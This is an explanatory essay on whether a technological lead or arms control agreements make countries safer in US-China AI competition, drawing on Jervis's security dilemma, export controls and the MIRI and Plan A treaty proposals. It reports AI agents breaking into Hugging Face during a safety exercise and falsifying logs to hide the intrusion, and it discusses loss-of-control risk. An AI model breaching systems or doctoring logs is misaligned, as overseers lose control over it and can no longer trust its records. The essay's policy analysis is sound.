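# Technological Lead, Arms Control Agreements and National Security in AI Competition

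## What the dispute is about and how things stand

Governments and AI companies propose two main ways to deal with the dangers of international competition over artificial intelligence. One is to keep a technological lead, so that one country's best systems stay ahead of a rival's in time or capability. The other is to reach an arms control agreement, in which possible enemies limit what weapons or dangerous technology they build, test, hold or use. The competition is mostly between the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time).

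Whether a technological lead or an arms control agreement would make a country secure depends on which dangers it needs protection from, and people who disagree about AI policy often have different dangers in mind.

### Four dangers

The most familiar danger is attack or coercion by a rival. A government with much stronger AI might win a war, or get its way by threatening one. At the extreme, it would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival.

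Miscalculation can also start a war that neither side wants. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that analysts cannot count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore disagree about which is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win. Automated warfare would also leave leaders less time to think in a crisis.

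Third parties could also misuse capable models. A criminal group could use one to break into a power grid, or a terrorist group could use one to design a pathogen. Accidents are another risk, including loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it in time. Small accidents of this kind have already happened. The US government-funded broadcaster VOA reported that in 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs that would have revealed the intrusion.

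A policy can work against one of these dangers and fail against another. A lead over China might deter Chinese coercion, but the leading country may lose control of its own system. A treaty between Washington and Beijing cannot bind a terrorist group, though it might restrict what the group can obtain. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would worsen several dangers together: a racing country could be overtaken, trigger a war, or lose control of what it builds.

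Claims about security also differ in strength. A policy guarantees security if the danger cannot come about while the policy holds, and contributes to security if it makes the danger less likely or less damaging. If one signatory cheats on a treaty, the treaty did not guarantee security, but it may still have contributed, because the other signatories may have built far less than they would have without it. Likewise, if a leading country suffers a serious attack, its lead did not guarantee security, but may still have made an attack less likely or less damaging.

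### The security dilemma

Most arguments about AI competition draw, knowingly or not, on *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978). The article describes how many of the things a state does to become safer make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size could also raid any coast, cut off any trade and isolate any colony. Britain's good intentions did not reassure its neighbours, because they knew that a government cannot bind its successors.

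On this account, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the fear of holding back while the other side arms. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. Jervis gives the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb as an example. Opponents of a crash programme thought the US margin of safety was so large that even a Soviet lead would not endanger the country. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. The same disagreement runs through the AI debate, where it concerns superintelligence.

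How severe the dilemma is depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory or to protect one's own. Jervis splits this into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on offence. To illustrate, suppose the answer is 50 cents. If a rival spends an extra $100 million, the state responds with $50 million, the rival then adds $25 million, and so on, with total extra spending staying below $200 million. If the answer is $1.50, each round is bigger than the last and the race never settles. The second question is whether, with the forces already in place, it is better to strike first. If it is, a crisis can turn into a war that both governments would have preferred to avoid.

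The other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. A state that builds only forts makes itself safer without frightening its neighbours, because forts cannot be used to invade. If it starts buying heavy mobile artillery, its neighbours have warning. A clear difference also gives arms control an obvious aim, which is to ban whatever is useful for attack. But the line is hard to draw. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. This difficulty is one likely reason such bans have been rare.

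Combining the two variables gives four cases.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and act like aggressors, and crises reward whoever strikes first. Nearest example: Europe before 1914. | The dilemma operates, but weakly. Both sides can be fairly safe at once. Jervis thinks most of history looks like this. |
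| **Offensive and defensive postures can be told apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can choose different weapons from aggressors and get warning of an attack. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

Leaders' beliefs about weapons matter as much as the weapons themselves. Before 1914 European leaders thought the attacker would win quickly, and they armed and mobilised accordingly. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the leaders had understood their own weapons, they would have been living in the doubly stable world. Nuclear weapons are unusual because no defence against them works, but an attacker expects to be destroyed in return. This is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the expected harm to the attacker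 too great, and it steadies relations much as a strong defence would.

### Where AI might fall

Analysts disagree about whether AI favours attack or defence. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI might help invent new biological weapons, find a rival's hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that stops every missile. Such a defence would threaten the rival by removing its deterrent. But they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even against a superintelligence. Others expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly. Even unjustified fears could make governments quick to use force, as they did in 1914.

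The war in Ukraine is the best battlefield evidence so far, and it arguably suggests that defenders have the advantage. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that massed armoured assaults now suffer ruinous losses because of cheap drones and dense sensor coverage, but cautions that later AI-enabled weapons could tip the balance back towards attackers. We can infer little from Ukraine about pathogens or computer networks. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can both use a tool that finds software flaws, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats it as an open question which side will benefit more overall. In biology, the same report cites one study in which attackers already have the advantage and AI may increase it.

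There may be no single answer to whether AI favours attackers or defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including how tempting it is to attack, how much damage an attack does and how hard it is to carry out. It concludes that a single balance is probably not worth defining. That seems right for AI as a whole, which could favour defenders on one battlefield and attackers in a laboratory in the same year.

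Outsiders find it hard to tell military from civilian AI, let alone offensive from defensive, because the same model can patch a hospital's software or break into it, and the same data centre can train a tutor or a weapon. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) connect this to work by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman on why arms treaties are scarce. Treaties face a transparency-security trade-off: inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they expose its military weaknesses. The trade-off is worst where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout a country's army and economy, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Narrower limits might have a better chance.

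So AI probably belongs in the upper row of the table, and the current dispute is over which column it belongs in. The common phrase "AI arms race" is also disputed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* summarises a 2021 article by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who argued that military spending on AI was growing far too slowly to count as an arms race and that the situation was better described as an ordinary security dilemma. Much has changed since 2021, but his point about the label still holds, because two countries can frighten each other with a technology that both are building mainly for commercial reasons.

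### Treaties, norms, hotlines and pledges

News reports use the word "agreement" for arrangements that do different things. A binding treaty, such as the one that limited American and Soviet missile defences, creates legal obligations, and other parties can point to a breach. A norm is a shared standard of conduct with no legal force. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin jointly declared in November 2026 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They restated a norm and gave up no warheads.

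A hotline is a means of communication that can help prevent a war by miscalculation or contain an accident after it has begun, but it does not limit anyone's weapons. A voluntary pledge is a promise that a government or company makes on its own and can withdraw. For instance, several countries have given assurances that humans will keep control of nuclear launches. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in control, especially a weaker one that is losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions.

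### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in Woodside, California, where Xi appeared to support an emergency channel. The follow-up in Geneva in 2024 failed. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, the legal limits on selling AI chips and chip-making machines abroad. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. This is a form of the security dilemma, in which the country that is behind sees the leader's offer of restraint as a plan to keep it behind. The size of the American lead is disputed.

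In November 2024, in Peru, the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The understanding covers only that use of AI. According to Sullivan, the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks.

Its attitude changed in spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Before Trump's visit to Beijing that May, officials discussed reviving the emergency channel, though one of them told reporters that its form was "yet to be determined". The two governments announced the channel only after the leaders' next summit, in Washington in September, where they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"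 dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House had left unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A channel would be needed if AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face got into Chinese or American infrastructure, because neither government has a clear way to assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, raised that case shortly before the November meeting.

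The next round of the dialogue was due in November, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on November 19 and discussed AI. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a less specific account, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

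It is unclear whether officials also held the planned working session. Bessent's account, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, mentions neither the session nor a start date for the incident channel. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding on military AI would work or who would monitor it. For now it is a vague norm, since "major" and "involved" could each be read in many ways.

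None of these steps limits how fast or how far anyone develops AI. The 2024 and November 2026 understandings concern how armed forces use it, and the dialogue and the channel concern what governments tell each other. The restrictions that affect development are one-sided. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no conflict between these limits and the agreement with Xi. In the same interview, he praised the agreement and called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are due to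 meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

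## The argument that a technological lead brings security

Staying ahead in AI is official American strategy. In the epigraph to *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan's introduction compares the contest to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily.

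Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" When he and Xi agreed on an incident channel that month, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said in June, "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us." Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported that he put this risk above concerns about safety and jobs.

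Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has argued at length that a technological lead brings security. Tarun Chhabra (2025), the company's head of national security, presented the argument to a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, describes two scenarios. In the good one, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument because it competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict. It has also given up some revenue for this position by refusing to serve majority Chinese-owned companies.

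### How a lead is supposed to protect

The most familiar part of the argument is deterrence. A government that expects to lose a war is less likely to start one, and AI could help a military win by improving targeting, coordinating drone swarms and finding flaws in enemy software. Anthropic argues that whoever controls a new model could field such abilities in "weeks, not years", and that the Chinese military is already buying Chinese models for these purposes. In the defence chapter of its plan, reprinted in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration similarly calls for the armed forces to "aggressively adopt AI" so that the United States keeps its "global military preeminence".

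Better models do not by themselves produce better forces, though. Chhabra himself told the senators that China's manufacturing and defence industry is more than twice the size of America's and that its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. He said American deterrence will not be credible if the country risks running out of critical munitions within weeks. A government can update software in weeks but needs years to build ships and missile factories. A lead in AI would therefore deter an attack only to the extent that the leading country has the hardware to use it.

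In cybersecurity, the argument rests on recent experience. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model to selected partners so they could repair their systems. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. For this purpose, a lead only has to last longer than the repairs, which may take a month for a browser and much longer for a power grid.

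Chhabra gives another example, which supports his case less well. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and humans stepped in only at the main decisions. Anthropic disrupted the campaign, which was easier because the attackers were using its product. But the attackers had not needed a Chinese model as good as the American ones, because they could misuse an American one.

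A lead in AI could also bring security through faster economic growth, because a richer country can afford more of everything, including arms. In remarks on economic security, the US Treasury Secretary listed AI and semiconductors among the industries a secure nation must be able to build for itself. Anthropic expects the effect to compound, because strong models would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. A lead in AI would then become a lead in other military technologies.

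Proponents also expect the leader to set the rules. Bessent said in May that the United States would put its best practices and values into AI and "then roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. The White House wants to export American chips, models and applications to allies, and to turn the present advantage into "an enduring global alliance". The security benefit would come from dependence, since a country that runs its hospitals and ministries on Chinese data centres gives Beijing influence over it. Chhabra warns that China could use subsidies and coercion to crowd out American and allied suppliers, as it did in 5G telecommunications. Bessent also claims that the lead helps in bargaining, and *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) quotes him saying that the two countries can have "wholesome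 discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead".

Finally, a lead might keep powerful tools from an authoritarian government. Dictators have always needed many people to watch, arrest and punish others, and those people can refuse. Anthropic argues that AI may remove this limit. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications on a scale that human officers could not manage alone. This is a serious reason to care who leads, but it mostly concerns the security of people living under such governments. An American lead would help them only if it kept the technology from their rulers, and much of what Anthropic describes in Xinjiang does not require a frontier model.

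### Export controls

Most of these benefits grow with the size of the gap, which a country can widen by speeding itself up or by slowing its rival down, as export controls do. Chhabra told the Senate that access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, is the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. By his account, China lags meaningfully only in computing power. It has plenty of engineers, and in 2024 it added more than ten times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States.

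The gap in chips is large. Chhabra estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and were produced in perhaps a hundred times the quantity. Anthropic cites an analysis of the companies' own plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

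Anthropic concedes that Chinese companies get around the controls. Smugglers move chips into China, and prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, over $2.5 billion worth of servers. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. Chinese labs use thousands of fraudulent accounts with American companies to train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic blames these workarounds for Chinese models being only months behind despite the shortage of chips. It wants Congress and the administration to stop them, and thinks the United States could then lock in the 12-to-24-month lead.

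The US government has not applied the strategy consistently. Chhabra urged it not to allow exports of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, but according to the report in AsiaOne, it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 by the following May. This may be partly because the administration also wants the world to use American technology. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) described the action plan as a shift from mainly restricting chips towards promoting American AI abroad. The two aims are compatible when the buyers are allies but conflict when they are Chinese, because every advanced chip sold to China makes it more dependent on American suppliers and also helps its labs catch up.

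Critics also object that controls push Chinese companies to learn to do without American chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the controls, and that researchers need computing power to discover more efficient methods. But China can evidently develop useful systems even when controls keep it from the very best ones. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites data suggesting that some Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks that one measurement company tracks, at roughly a fifth of the cost of American models.

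### Decisive strategic advantage

Some writers make the much stronger claim that a large enough lead would settle the contest by giving its holder a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite two main sources for this claim: the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The argument usually depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that can do AI research build better systems, which then do the research even faster. If that happened, a country that started a few months ahead could soon be many generations of technology ahead. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a comparison of the winner to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

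Unlike the Aztecs, China has nuclear weapons, so a country with a technological lead could impose its will on China only if it first removed China's ability to strike back. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent systems could do this by using sensors to locate an enemy's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines, and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Others imagine a perfect missile defence, or a cyberattack that stops launch orders from arriving.

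James Fearon argues against this in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by the RAND Corporation. To disarm a well-prepared rival, he argues, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. That takes thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse against the real target. If an attack needed 1,000 independent steps to go right, and each had a 99.9% chance, the whole attack would succeed about 37% of the time. Backups would improve those odds, but the defender can also worsen them, for instance with decoys. One of Fearon's colleagues suggests that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could keep their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

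Fearon thinks missile defence would be even harder. Missiles can change course at random in flight, and no computer can predict random changes it has no information about. A state could also deliver a bomb without a missile, by smuggling small devices into the enemy's country the way traffickers smuggle drugs, or by releasing underwater drones near enemy ports. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it feared American missile defences. Fearon thinks the effects of cyberattacks would probably be temporary, and that governments can guard against them by disconnecting nuclear systems from outside networks.

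His best evidence is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads than the United States. Yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. If a lead that large gives the United States so little power over a small nuclear state, a lead in AI is unlikely to give it much more over China.

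### What can be said back

One reply is that nuclear weapons deter only some threats. Goldstein and Salib note that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Russia knew that the United States would not risk its own cities over Ukraine. On their account, a United States that lost the AI race could still defend its territory but could no longer count on winning distant conflicts, such as one over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon grants much of this, accepting that the first country to use advanced AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory. He also mentions the possibility that China would try to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A lead might therefore determine who controls Taiwan, even if it could never be used to replace China's government.

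Another reply is that countermeasures take time, and a rival might be vulnerable while it builds them. But the attacker would also need time to manufacture its sensors and drones and train its forces to use them, and the rival might notice. How vulnerable the rival would be depends on whether AI speeds up factories as much as research, which nobody knows.

Rendall and colleagues go further and compare humans speculating about superintelligence to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. They argue that a threat can be likely even if we cannot picture it. Fearon answers that if we assume a machine could have any power consistent with physics, the only sensible policy is to destroy all such work at once. Racing to build the machine would not make sense, he says, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. His answer seems right as far as it goes. If we assume that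 much power, we have little reason to think that the country that built the machine would be the one to benefit.

Fearon's argument about disarming a nuclear power is probably the stronger one, at least when the rival takes precautions. But Goldstein and Salib expect frightened governments to protect themselves by letting more officers launch weapons, or by building automatic systems like the Soviet "dead hand". Both precautions would raise the risk of an accidental nuclear war. The leader could then be less safe than before, even though its lead had never actually threatened anyone's arsenal.

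### Whether falling behind is worse

A technological lead might be better than the alternative even if it guarantees nothing. Anthropic tries to show this with a bad scenario in which Chinese military hackers have got further into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries, and cheap Chinese data centres have given Beijing influence across poorer markets. Companies and governments in close competition are also more tempted to skip safety measures. Kumari reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to pace AI development but warns that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects could overtake them.

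The argument that leading is safer than trailing is convincing for attack and coercion, since few governments would want a hostile rival to have better cyberweapons. It is weaker for accidents, because a system that escapes its operators' control could do much the same harm whichever country built it. It also leaves out the possibility that both countries hold back. Supporters of a lead answer that this option is not really available. Amodei, for example, thinks the incentive to break a broad limit on the rate of AI development could be enormous.

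Chinese officials can make the same argument about being second to the United States, and the stronger the argument is, the more reason both countries have to race. Fearon's objection also applies to both countries. If the United States could not use a lead to disarm China, then China could not use one to disarm the United States, and being second would be harmful but survivable. Anyone who cites nuclear deterrence to play down the danger of an American lead should therefore also play down the danger of a Chinese one.

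### A small lead and a large one

Much of the argument for a lead is an argument for a large lead. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead. In its bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are a few months behind and democracies "enjoy no security advantages over China in AI". Anthropic's account therefore implies that a gap not much smaller than its 2026 estimate could bring almost no security if China adopts its models faster and the United States does not use its advantage.

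That may be too pessimistic about cybersecurity, where Mythos showed that even a few months can help defenders who repair their systems quickly. It is more plausible for conventional forces, because a lead of a few months would usually end before an army had bought new equipment and learned to use it. A lead of 12 to 24 months would allow more time for repairs and some military uses and, Anthropic adds, for democracies to set rules. Neither lead would be decisive unless an intelligence explosion or something similar widened it.

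A lead large enough to bring security would also be the most frightening to a rival. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. Leaders who believed that might attack before the gap became permanent. Karl Mueller, writing in the Perry World House collection, thinks such a preventive attack is the most relevant route from an AI race to war, though he adds that China might prefer to follow closely behind and copy what the Americans build. The risk of an attack would depend more on what Chinese leaders believe about the lead than on its actual size.

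## The argument that binding agreements bring security

A lead large enough to protect one country may frighten the other into attacking, so both might be safer if they agreed on limits. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin made the classic case for such agreements in *Strategy and Arms Control*, published in 1961, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building up long-range nuclear missiles. They argued that governments can cooperate without trusting each other, because even enemies share some interests. Both want to avoid a war that starts by accident or because each fears the other is about to strike, to limit the damage if a war does start, and to spend less on preparing for it.

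On this view, a government can sign a treaty for the same reason it buys a missile, to protect itself. Schelling and Halperin left open whether the best arms control measures would cut weapons, add certain kinds or change how armies deploy them. Their idea of arms control also included informal understandings in which each side holds back as long as the other does.

### Why both sides may race

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back or race. The table scores each outcome from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's score first.

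| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, because racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI paused its training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

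An agreement can solve the dilemma if cheating is likely enough to be detected, but a signature alone is not enough because either country could sign and then race in secret. Suppose B catches A cheating in time with probability p and then starts racing too, which cuts A's score from 4 to 2. Cheating then gives A an average score of 4 − 2p. Complying gives it 3, so A does better by complying if p is more than one half. If other countries also punish A when it is caught, cutting its score to 1, cheating averages only 4 − 3p, and any chance of detection above one in three makes complying the better choice.

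The numbers are arbitrary, but they illustrate why an agreement can work even if inspectors miss some breaches. Detection also protects the country that complies, since it can respond before it ends up with the worst outcome. All this depends on B discovering the breach before A gains a decisive advantage.

### Why advocates think AI suits an agreement

Advocates think AI differs from earlier weapons mainly because it could harm the country that wins the race. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, compares AI with nuclear weapons in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). A country's own nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to blow up on it by accident, but Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. He adds that a president could hardly use nuclear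 weapons to become a dictator at home, but might use superintelligence to do so.

The payoffs change if racing also endangers the winner. Suppose that if either country races, there is a probability q of a disaster with a payoff of −20 for both. Racing while the other country holds back is now worth 4 − 24q, which is less than the 3 from holding back too once q is above about 4%. A country that expects its rival to comply therefore has good reason to comply, even without punishment. But if it expects its rival to race, it will still race, because holding back alone would not remove the danger. The agreement mainly has to convince each government that the other is complying.

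This works only if leaders believe in the danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. The Chinese officials who, in Geneva in 2024, dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern would presumably have put q close to zero.

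Advocates also think governments could monitor AI more easily than most software, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. China's own chip industry is an exception and would need separate monitoring. A data centre with 100,000 top chips is hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

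This might help governments control the training of the largest models. It would not help them control AI in general, an effort that Katzke and Futerman think is unlikely to succeed.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. They think learning this could take decades. Their draft treaty has 15 articles, and they describe its numbers as best guesses.

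The central limit is on training, which they measure by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs:

- Governments would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Below 10²², developers could train what they liked.
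- People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

The ban would cover models already on the market in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they set a low limit on training operations. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

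To enforce the training limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be a slow way to break the limit. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty.

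The draft would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea". They propose this because better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² operations in a little over four years would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ does now. Governments would prohibit or closely supervise research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

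The United States and China would lead the coalition. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. Scher and colleagues want nearly every other country to join. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without stopping anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

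Each country would monitor the other through inspectors and its own intelligence agencies, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The council could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. However, both council members would have to approve each of these inspections, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. This looks like a serious gap, because the other country could treat the refusal as a sign of guilt but could not inspect the site.

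Penalties would start with extra monitoring, loss of hardware and economic sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb a facility if it had credible evidence that someone was using it to develop superintelligence, and the other members would promise in advance not to treat this as aggression. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and then surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. These terms might restrain a small country, but China and the United States seem unlikely to obey the exit clause, or to accept an air strike on their own soil because they had once promised to. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and that sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

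### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*. It sets out Plan A, which would allow AI to keep advancing, but more slowly and in public. The plan is presented as a story about the years to 2040, though the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted.

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」*, a Japanese summary, gives the main dates. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop training new models, while people continue to use the old ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium to manage AI development. The two governments then allow more capable models in steps. In 2035 they pause when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and they spend the next few years on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals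 people intend. In 2040 they judge the problem solved and let development restart. Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if they had not solved it.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side could audit. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. If either country cheated by using the rest in a secret project, they calculate that it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

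Unlike MIRI, the planners want AI research to be public. Companies would publish how they train their models but keep secret the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Outsiders could then check for dangerous methods, and dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders, so that no company or president would control the only powerful systems. But secret projects could read the research too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, estimates that under full openness such projects could use about 38% of all progress, compared with 7% under the most secretive arrangement it considers.

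The planners also worry that if the deal collapsed, the world would have many more chips than in 2029, so a new race would be faster than the one the deal had stopped. They propose that the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and that China build its own in Canada. Both host countries would have to agree. If the United States or China tried to seize the other's chips, the owner would destroy them, and both powers would fall back on smaller agreed stocks. The planners call this "mutually assured compute destruction".

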